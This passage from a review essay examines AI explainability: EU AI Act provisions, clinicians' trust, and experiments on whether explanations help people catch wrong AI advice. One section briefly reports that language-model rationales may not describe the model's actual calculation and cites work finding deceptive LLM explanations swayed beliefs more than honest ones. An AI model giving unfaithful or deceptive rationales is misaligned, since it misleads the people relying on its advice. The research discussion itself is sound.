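It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86, the right to an explanation, before December 2027. As amended, Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, postpones the sections that contain Articles 13 and 14, but not Article 86. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the general starting date for the rest of the Act has not changed. On that reading, people already have the right to an explanation. But the right applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027.

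None of these articles requires a model to be readable in Rudin's sense. Article 13 requires enough transparency for people to use the output properly, which a developer might achieve with good instructions and honest accuracy figures. Article 14 relies on human overseers and requires the system to enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. The law largely assumes that a warning and an override button are enough for people to catch a model's errors, an assumption that experiments can test.

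Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say. But it requires an explanation of the decision, so a bank might comply by saying that the score counted heavily and that the applicant's income was low, without describing how the model calculated the score. Article 86 also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. If the doctor's model falls under the Act solely as a medical device, her patient has no claim under Article 86. He has none under the GDPR right either if the doctor made up her own mind, since the decision was not solely automated. He then has to rely on the doctor's ordinary duty to explain her treatment decisions to patients.

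## Does opacity keep people from using a model?

Critics also predict that people will not use opaque models, so patients and customers will miss any benefit the models could bring. This prediction combines three claims: that people say they distrust opaque models, that they decline to use them, and that explanations would change this. Each can be true without the others. The doctor on the night shift might tell an interviewer that she would never trust a score without reasons, yet look at it every night because it is on her screen. Or she might ignore it because it arrives after she has finished her round, and a list of feature weights would not change that.

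### What clinicians say

Many clinicians ask for reasons when researchers show them an AI tool. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who care for HIV patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. Each tried a mock-up of a tool for predicting viral failure, when treatment no longer suppresses the virus. The mock-up showed three hypothetical patients, at low, medium and high risk, and used an explanation method called LIME to highlight the features behind a prediction. On average, the clinicians gave it 4.33 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.96 for trust. One said she would probably trust the risk figure more if she understood how the tool had calculated it.

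The clinicians wanted explanations mostly when the prediction clashed with their own judgement, according to Wu and colleagues, who quote only one of them on this point. That clinician would open the explanation if the tool gave a high-risk rating to a patient who seemed to be at moderate or low risk, but probably wouldn't if the two agreed. If most clinicians behave this way, they read explanations when this could change a decision, which is a sensible use of a busy person's time. But nobody then looks into cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake.

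Much of the hesitation in South Carolina had causes other than opacity. Prescribers worried about their responsibility for decisions and about liability, while support staff worried about how the tool would fit into their work. Several wanted it to take account of housing, money and family support, which they use themselves to predict who will stop taking medication. One clinician could already see the risk from a patient's viral load and wanted the tool to suggest what to do about it. The same clinician thought companies were rushing AI out, but was willing to try the tool alongside the usual way of working to see whether it helped.

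Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, heard similar reservations from psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy service in Southern Denmark. They interviewed five of the nine people on the screening team. The model uses an applicant's questionnaire answers to recommend treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia, and displays the features for and against each option. The psychologists tried it on four invented patients. One had low scores on every questionnaire, and several psychologists were unsure what to make of him until they saw in the explanation a question they had overlooked, on which he had said he had a phobia.

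All five psychologists came to trust the model to some extent. They objected that it did not use what applicants write in their own words, which one called the main source of information, and they wanted to know that it would identify anyone at risk of suicide. Some would let it send clear cases straight to an interview, but one thought it unethical to let it turn people away, and another would not trust it to make a diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues had given them no figures on the model's accuracy, so they based their trust on whether the explanations made sense to them and whether the model's output matched their own views. Because the explanations were always available, the study cannot show how much the psychologists would have trusted the model without them.

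A survey in Romania reached more people but asked about intentions. Tănase, Zaharia and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Literacy, Governance Readiness, and Adoption Intentions in Romanian Healthcare*, questioned 109 doctors, nurses, managers, lawyers and computer staff, a convenience sample rather than a random one. About half scored 4 or more out of 5 on intention to use or support AI in their work. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers found these links with high intention:

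| Factor | Odds ratio for high intention |
|---|---|
| Previous training in AI | 2.10 |
| Knowledge of AI legislation, per standard deviation | 1.85 |
| Trust in AI, per standard deviation | 1.72 |
| Perceived burden of complying with the rules, per standard deviation | 0.64 |

An odds ratio of 1.72 means that if one respondent had an even chance of high intention, a similar respondent with trust one standard deviation higher would have a chance of about 63%. If the second respondent instead had a perceived compliance burden one standard deviation higher, the chance would be about 39%. The survey did not measure opacity or explanations, so it cannot show whether trust was low because models were hard to understand. It also cannot show cause and effect, since people who already want to use AI may sign up for training. Other studies find that people who know less about AI are more open to it.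 Lawyers and compliance staff knew the legislation best but were less keen than doctors to adopt AI. More respondents already used some AI at work (42%) than had received any training in it (38%).

An explanation would do little about most of these obstacles. It could show a psychologist that the model had not used an applicant's own account, but she would still have to read the account herself. It cannot settle who is liable for a mistake, and it takes time to read. It could be more useful to clinicians who are deciding what to do for a patient. One in South Carolina said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no way to get around, that would be the first thing to fix. But an explanation could still mislead them, because a feature can change the model's output without causing the outcome, as the asthma rule showed.

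None of these researchers measured how much each obstacle contributes to a decision not to use a model. But the clinicians in South Carolina and Denmark hesitated even when they had explanations, so opacity was almost certainly not their only obstacle, and probably not the largest.

### Use without understanding

The popularity of chatbots shows that opacity does not by itself keep people away. ChatGPT is opaque for all three reasons Burrell describes. OpenAI keeps most of the details secret, few users could follow them anyway, and even the engineers cannot trace how the model arrives at a typical answer. Early in 2026 OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, has a table that puts the figure at 1.2 billion for September and October. It also reports that over 100 million people or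 businesses were paying by December. Google and Meta each claim about a billion or more users for their own assistants, counted monthly rather than weekly, according to *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

Use on this scale does not prove that people trust the models. They often ask a chatbot for things they can check at a glance, such as a reworded email, and on Jacovi and Miller's account that requires no trust. Four of the five Danish psychologists were already experimenting with generative AI in their private lives, and one of them said that what they trusted was their own interpretation of its ideas. The stakes are also lower in everyday use. Someone who follows a bad recipe ruins their own dinner, but a doctor who follows a bad score may harm a patient who had no say in the decision, and will be held responsible. So the figures refute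 the claim that people refuse to use what they cannot understand, but they are little guide to how professionals will treat an opaque model in a hospital or a bank.

Users may also be unable to see how good a model is, which is a separate problem from not seeing how it works. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI*, using the economists' idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell bad products (lemons) from good ones. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AIs, and earned 30 coins for every correct answer.

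Good AIs were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, depending on the group. The researchers renewed the pool after each decision, so nobody could find a good AI and stick with it. Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw how accurate each AI had been in tests, though a third of the lemons tested well. A smaller group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, saw the quality of each AI's training data too, so they could identify the one good AI with certainty.

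Showing people the AIs' accuracy had no detectable effect on how often they delegated, although Erlei and colleagues had expected people to delegate more as they learned more about the AIs. It did lead people to choose fewer lemons, however many the pool contained, and to earn more when there were three or six. With three lemons, the gain was about 36 coins over ten decisions, or slightly more than one extra correct answer. With nine, three of the four AIs that tested well were lemons, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

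Participants without full information about the AIs' quality relied on them too little when three of the ten were lemons and too much when nine were. They handed over about 60% of their decisions in the first case and about a third in the second. Learning immediately whether each answer was right improved their choices only slightly.

Full information raised delegation, but only to 57.7% of decisions. Participants earned roughly a fifth less than they would have by always choosing the good AI. The researchers suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AIs, but they did not test these explanations. The AIs gave no reasons for their answers, so some participants may have delegated less because they could not see how the AIs reached them. Participants were also new to the tasks and played for very small sums. Still, the experiment shows that people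 can make good use of a model's record without knowing how it works. Better information may also improve their results without making them use AI more often.

### Do explanations raise trust?

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure the link between explanations and trust. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer-science publications from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust", and kept 90 of the 1,305 they found. Using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from one study to the next, they found an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.218.

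Squaring 0.196 gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The effect is less negligible than 4% may sound. Suppose the same correlation came from an experiment in which half the participants saw explanations. If you picked one person from each half at random, the one who had seen explanations would report more trust about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. The 0.196 is also an average, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies. The spread they report implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

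If people rate both how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, a correlation between the two ratings does not show that explanations cause trust. People who already trust a system may judge its explanations generously, and people may rate a well-designed product highly on both.

It is also hard to tell what went into the average. Atf and Lewis say that they excluded qualitative and mixed studies that did not report statistics, yet they list 30 of their 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Those 30 may have reported some figures, but Atf and Lewis do not say how they derived correlations from them. Only 18 of the 90 studies focused on designing interfaces for explanations, while 17 were about data governance and ethics, so "explainability" may have meant different things across them. Atf and Lewis also give the main result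 as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, and describe it as both weak and moderate. The link is probably positive and modest on average, but it is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

Experiments are better at showing cause, because the researchers control who sees an explanation and when. Several recent ones found that explanations raise trust. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people who made loan decisions with an AI's help rated their trust on a five-point scale. The average was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that people trusted an AI code reviewer more when it tied its reasons to specific changes in the code than when it gave no reasons. The type of explanation accounted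 for about 20% of the variation in trust that remained after removing differences between people, so this figure is not comparable with the 4% in the meta-analysis.

People may trust an explained model more because they feel they understand it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote explanations to accompany charts of another model's reasoning. Adding the text raised trust by 0.255 points on average, and 0.239 of that was associated with a rise in how well people thought they understood the AI. After the researchers controlled for this feeling, the explanations had no detectable further effect on trust. But the experiment measured perceived understanding, which a fluent but incorrect explanation of the model could also raise.

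These experiments measured trust by questionnaire. People's stated willingness to rely on an AI predicts their behaviour only moderately well, so a rise in trust does not necessarily mean that they would use the model more. Their trust may also be misplaced. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people trained to mark brief arousals in sleep recordings did so by hand, with a black-box AI, and with an AI that gave explanations. Their average trust was 7.3 for the black box, 8.8 for the explained version and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The researchers concluded that one participant, who performed poorly, had misplaced trust, but the average still counts that trust in favour of explanations.

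## Do explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice?

Researchers originally hoped that people would use explanations to check a model's advice. The doctor would read why her patient scored 35% and follow the score only if the reasons made sense to her. For some years the evidence looked encouraging. In experiments on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and predicting house prices, people did better with an AI that explained its advice than alone.

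Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed these experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone nearly always did better than people with the AI's help. In one experiment, participants judged hotel reviews correctly 51% of the time by themselves and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than people, they can improve simply by agreeing with it more often, so the experiments could not show whether explanations had helped anyone recognise the AI's mistakes.

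### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues tested this question with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. If a person and an AI of similar ability make different mistakes, each can correct the other, and together they can be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance.

The team recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, others judged 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The LSAT questions require logical reasoning but no knowledge of law. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants earned more for accuracy, and those judging reviews got an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

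Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the simplest explanation used LIME to highlight the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Another version also highlighted, in a second colour, words that supported the opposite answer, and an "adaptive" version did so only when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers found no software that could write sensible explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of them wrote a sentence or two supporting each option, with help from a preparation book.

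The AI's advice improved results on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding explanations produced no measurable further gain. With the simplest highlights, people scored 88%.

That average was flat because two opposite effects offset each other. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than those who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer in both cases.

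With the book reviews, however, people who saw the simplest highlights were about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants soon learned to be wary of the AI because most people could see these mistakes for themselves. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The AI was also wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, so one or two odd reviews may have made much of the difference. Still, a highlighted phrase plausibly does less harm when the error is obvious.

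Explanations also had little to add to what participants could learn from the AI's confidence. In each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were on the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. A participant who read more carefully whenever confidence fell below about 89% would have been on guard for nearly all of them. The adaptive explanations were also based on confidence, and people who saw them agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But they were no more accurate, perhaps because someone who doubts the AI's answer to a hard question still has to find the right one.

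### Pooled results

Later reviews are no more encouraging. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. People can fall short of this standard even when the AI helps them. The hotel-review participants, for example, improved a great deal with the AI's help, but the AI alone did better. The comparison covers AI help in general, with or without explanations. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which looked at explanations specifically, found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explaining the advice did not improve it further.

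Both of those results concern performance, whereas Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. They count seven studies in which some feature of the design or the setting improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened it and six with no clear effect. Most of the successful methods made people think before accepting the advice, for example by having them answer first or by offering a second opinion. The methods with no effect included feature weights, similar cases and displays of the AI's uncertainty.

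A count like this is crude because it gives small and large studies the same weight. It can also record "no effect" where an explanation made people better at accepting correct advice but worse at rejecting incorrect advice. Explanations did help in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues that introduced RAIR and RSR, where feature weights led people to adopt correct advice more often without making them less likely to reject incorrect advice.

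The larger problem is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, many of them crowd workers, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. An explanation is supposed to let people compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge, but most of these participants had little relevant knowledge. Seven of the studies also used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

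A person can lose accuracy by following an AI too often or too rarely. She can also follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two kinds of loss. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. It then compares her score with the scores an ideal judge would get. This judge sees the same case, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

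The calculation needs four scores:

- **Baseline:** the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- **Best possible score:** what the ideal judge would achieve.
- **Best score at her reliance:** what the ideal judge would achieve if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- **Actual score:** what the real person achieved.

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at her reliance) ÷ (best possible score − baseline)

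discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance − actual score) ÷ (best possible score − baseline)

In the earlier invented example, the doctor and the AI disagreed about 60 of her 200 patients, and the AI was right about 40 of those 60. She would have scored 80% if she had always followed the AI, and 90% if she had always known whether to believe the AI or herself.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
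|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she followed the AI | 40 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| Best score at that reliance | 90% | 84% |
| Actual score | 78% | 80% |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0.6 |
| Discrimination loss | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The AI was right in 40 of its disagreements with the doctor. Without explanations, she also followed it in 40 disagreements, but it was wrong in 12 of them. She needed to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and telling her to trust the AI more or less would not have addressed that. With explanations, she followed it in 52 disagreements, so at least 12 of those decisions were mistakes.

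In the last row, her discrimination loss fell from 1.2 to 0.4 because explanations made her more compliant, not because her judgement improved. Someone who nearly always follows the AI has few chances left to choose badly. A doctor who accepted all the advice unread would have a discrimination loss of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the reliance loss.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to the LSAT task from Bansal's experiment. In every group, people followed the AI somewhat more often than the ideal judge would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Bansal and colleagues had blamed overreliance for the failure of explanations, but on this analysis, making people more sceptical of all the AI's answers would have helped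 little, because they needed to know which ones were wrong.

The ideal judge knows far more than any participant could, so the gap between her score and theirs exaggerates how much a better screen might help. The researchers repeated the analysis with a more cautious estimate of the best possible score and reached the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues also argue that an ideal judge could already work out everything in an explanation that software computes from the case and the model's output. Such an explanation may still help real people by saving them work or directing their attention, but unlike a record of the model's accuracy, it doesn't give them new evidence about whether the model is right. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews, they found that people who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heat maps over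 the text, with a similar reliance loss. They suggest designing explanations to show where a model tends to succeed and fail, instead of describing how it reaches its answers.

### Heat maps in a factory and on chest X-rays

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from people doing their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each had 35 minutes to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing or wrong component. An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a fault. About half the workers saw only the score, while the others also saw a heat map of where the AI suspected a defect. Everyone had a reference picture of a faultless board, as they do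 in their normal work.

The researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion. The results below use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty boards (or diseased lungs) that people caught and the share of sound boards (or healthy lungs) that they correctly passed.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
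|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled incorrect advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heat maps, the factory workers followed more of the correct advice and overruled more of the incorrect advice, and they spent no more time on each board. They also slightly outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% by itself.

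Radiologists with heat maps were also more accurate than those without, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for that difference, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. The reported averages imply that radiologists with heat maps saw a lesion on about 23% of the clear scans, compared with 32% for those without. The paper's discussion says that experts with heat maps were more likely both to follow correct advice and to overrule incorrect advice, but only the factory results support the claim about incorrect advice.

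The figures for overruling also rest on very few images. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. On the boards, workers failed to overrule an average of about 0.7 errors with the score alone and 0.2 with heat maps. The difference was statistically significant, but about five images can't represent all the ways a factory's AI can fail.

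Heat maps helped the workers catch errors but did not help the radiologists. One likely reason is that a worker can check a heat map against the board. If it marks a corner, she compares that corner with the reference picture and sees a missing component or a speck of dust. A radiologist who looks at a marked patch of lung still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion.

A test with online workers who had no training in the job fits this account. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy on the same inspection task by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the Siemens staff. Comparing two pictures doesn't require much expertise once a heat map has marked the right spot. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also cites research in which people's ability to verify a claim themselves predicted their reliance better than whether they had an explanation did.

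However, participants in Bansal's experiment could check the highlighted words against the beer review, and they still accepted more wrong answers. If the AI highlighted "a lovely golden colour" in a review that went on to complain about the taste, checking that phrase didn't show whether the review as a whole was positive. In the factory, a missing component was enough to show that a board was defective. So an explanation probably has to point to something that people can check quickly and that decides the case. Nobody has yet tested this by varying how checkable the heat maps are, and the factory differed from the other experiments in many other ways, including the workers' long experience and the AI's accuracy.

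### More correct decisions, no more errors caught

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the model's advice was right three times out of four. Half the participants saw a short written explanation with the advice. Independently of this, half saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

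The study counts reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision is correct. By this measure, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points among people who also saw the separate assessments. The combined effect was only narrowly statistically significant.

Accuracy rose with explanations because people followed the AI more often. They followed 74.6% of correct advice with explanations, up from 69.9% without them. They overruled 37.7% of incorrect advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, following it more often was bound to raise accuracy.

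Participants could tell correct advice from incorrect advice to some extent, but more information did not make them better at it. With the advice alone, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the incorrect advice, a gap of about 12 points. With both explanations and separate assessments, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and 64.6% of the incorrect advice, a gap of about 13 points. Even this group made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, while always following the advice would have made them right 75% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people who overruled the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one.

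The separate assessments had a clearer downside than the explanations. They led people to follow more correct advice but to overrule less of the incorrect advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%). The researchers had expected the assessments to help most when the one based on the photographs disagreed with the one based on the specifications, because the disagreement would warn people to look more closely. Instead, people ignored the disagreements and grew more confident in the advice when the two assessments agreed.

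In this experiment, agreement didn't make the AI's advice more likely to be correct, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate with or without it. In ordinary life, two assessments that agree are often better evidence than one, so participants were applying a sensible habit where it didn't work. They couldn't have learned this from the screen, and users of a real system may not know when agreement is uninformative either.

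### Rationales written by language models

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of a written rationale matters. They asked 320 people to use a short table of facts to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, gave a prediction for each case. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also saw a rationale the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

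The researchers had expected more persuasive rationales to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. Reliance rose, but only the neutral rationales raised it significantly. The most extreme style seems to have put some people off, and it also made them slower to decide.

In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. People who saw only a prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. With rationales, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. About 30% of people in the prediction-only and neutral groups did better than the AI, compared with 23% in the two persuasive groups, though the difference could easily be chance.

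The study also cites Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people tend to overestimate how accurate a language model is when it explains its answers. This mistake is understandable, because a colleague who gives clear, relevant reasons for a view has usually thought about it. But a language model can write equally clear reasons for right and wrong answers.

### Why a fluent rationale may not describe the calculation

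A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Marusich's team told GPT-4o to write "pass" or "fail" first and then give its reasons, so the written reasons cannot have helped produce the verdict. They may mention the facts that influenced it, but they may also mention facts that people usually give as reasons for such a verdict, such as the student's study time, even if those had little influence.

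If a developer asks a model to give its reasons before its answer, the answer may depend on those reasons. But a reader cannot tell from the text whether the model would have given the same answer after quite different reasons.

The LSAT explanations in Bansal's experiment are an extreme case. A neural network chose the answers, but a researcher wrote the explanations, including a plausible one for every wrong option. These explanations could not have told participants anything about how the network worked, yet they made people more willing to accept its answers. According to Marusich and colleagues, Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

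One response is to compute an explanation by another method and use the language model only to put it into words. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) in which a language model turned SHAP's feature weights into short stories. Users who read the stories understood the predicting model much better than users who saw the weights alone, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

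### An assistant that answers questions

A user could also ask for the explanation she wants. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was correct on seven of them. One group received only the advice. Another could also browse five kinds of explanation on a dashboard, including SHAP's feature weights and counterfactuals.

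Three more groups got the same explanations through a chat window. In the basic version, users picked questions from a menu. The second version also reminded them which features they had relied on for their first answer and prompted them to compare these with those the AI had used. In the third, users could type any question, and an assistant built on GPT-4 chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

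| What people saw | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with a menu | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Chat with reminders of their own reasons | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 assistant | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 minutes |

When the AI was wrong, people who had only its advice kept a correct first answer 57% of the time. People with the GPT-4 assistant did so 11% of the time and spent nearly three times as long on the study. All four groups with explanations kept their correct answers significantly less often than the group without. Only the group with the menu had a significantly higher RAIR, and differences in accuracy were negligible. The reminders meant to make people weigh the AI's reasons against their own did not noticeably help.

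These measures are rough for any one person because the AI was wrong about only three applicants, which gave each participant at most three chances to stand by a correct answer. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the rest of the study. But the fall from 0.57 to 0.11 is very large, and the results for the dashboard and the simpler chats changed in the same direction.

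He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an "illusion of explanatory depth", the feeling of understanding something better than they do. They did not test this directly, but one result fits it. When participants named the three features that mattered most to their decisions, their answers matched the AI's top features least well in the GPT-4 group. The assistant drew on real calculations from standard explanation tools, so invented reasons are unlikely to be the whole problem, and even an accurate explanation of a model's calculation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

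### Showing the evidence

An AI can show people the material it used so they can judge its answer themselves. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as its construction used. The AI was wrong about half of the claims. For each one, participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research, and they could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group saw a written rationale for the verdict, another a rationale for how certain the AI was, and a third only the verdict and a percentage.

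The type of rationale made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict.

| | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 73% | 36% |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Rationale for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% |

Participants distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice far better here than in the used-car experiment. All three groups used correct verdicts roughly twice as often as incorrect ones. They said they relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else, and nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Some found the rationales useful together with the evidence, because they could see where the AI had misread it. One wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

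Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence enabled people to judge the AI's output successfully. That is plausible, but every participant had the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have done without them. Participants could also reject an answer by asking for more research, which is easier than committing to the opposite answer, so the results are hard to compare with those of other experiments.

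The rationales led people to read less. Of those who saw none, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, where the documents were one click away and participants had up to five minutes per claim. People who read the evidence may still misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

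## How does knowing about AI change what people make of its output?

Most people in these experiments knew little about the AI advising them. Someone who understands AI better might be less easily persuaded by a fluent explanation, or quicker to notice when a case is beyond the model's abilities. Researchers call this understanding AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems do, roughly how they work and where they fail. If it protects people from bad advice, a hospital could train its doctors instead of redesigning the software they use.

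### Tested and self-rated knowledge

Researchers measure AI literacy either by testing people or by asking them to rate themselves. A test has questions with right answers, such as what a "token" is (a word or part of a word that a language model handles as one unit). In a self-rating, people say how much they agree with statements about themselves, for example that they can use AI tools skilfully.

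Das, Thompson and Bego (2026), in *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, gave 212 students in their first week at the University of Louisville a test of generative AI literacy and asked them to rate their own. On average, the students answered 58% of the 11 test questions correctly and rated themselves at 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between the two was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Students who had used generative AI more rated themselves higher (0.68 against 0.60) but did worse on the test (55% against 60%).

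The test was short and its questions were not very consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.53 where 1 would be perfect. A noisy test can hide a real correlation, but the standard correction for noise in both measures raises this one only to about 0.11. The result for experienced users is less certain. Five percentage points is about half a question, and one of the questions is out of date. The answer marked correct is that a generative AI tool is unlikely to summarise the latest market trends accurately because its data stop at a cutoff date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a student who uses one every day may have lost the mark because they knew that.

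The mismatch also appears outside Louisville. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report one in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. In *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) note that what people know and what they think they know are often uncorrelated or only weakly correlated, in AI as in other subjects. Das and colleagues also cite work by Jin and colleagues in which test scores predicted people's performance on AI-assisted tasks better than self-ratings did. Asking people how much they know about AI therefore measures something closer to confidence, and the results may not apply to people who actually know more.

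### Less knowledge, more openness

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups about this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and between 64% and 74% of each group shared that expectation. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

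Seven studies then found mostly the opposite. One compared 27 countries using an index of AI talent and an opinion poll. Where the talent score was twice as high, the share of people agreeing with favourable statements about AI was about six percentage points lower, or about four after the researchers adjusted for each country's level of development. But the index counts things like AI jobs, courses and programming activity, so it describes a country's specialists better than the people polled.

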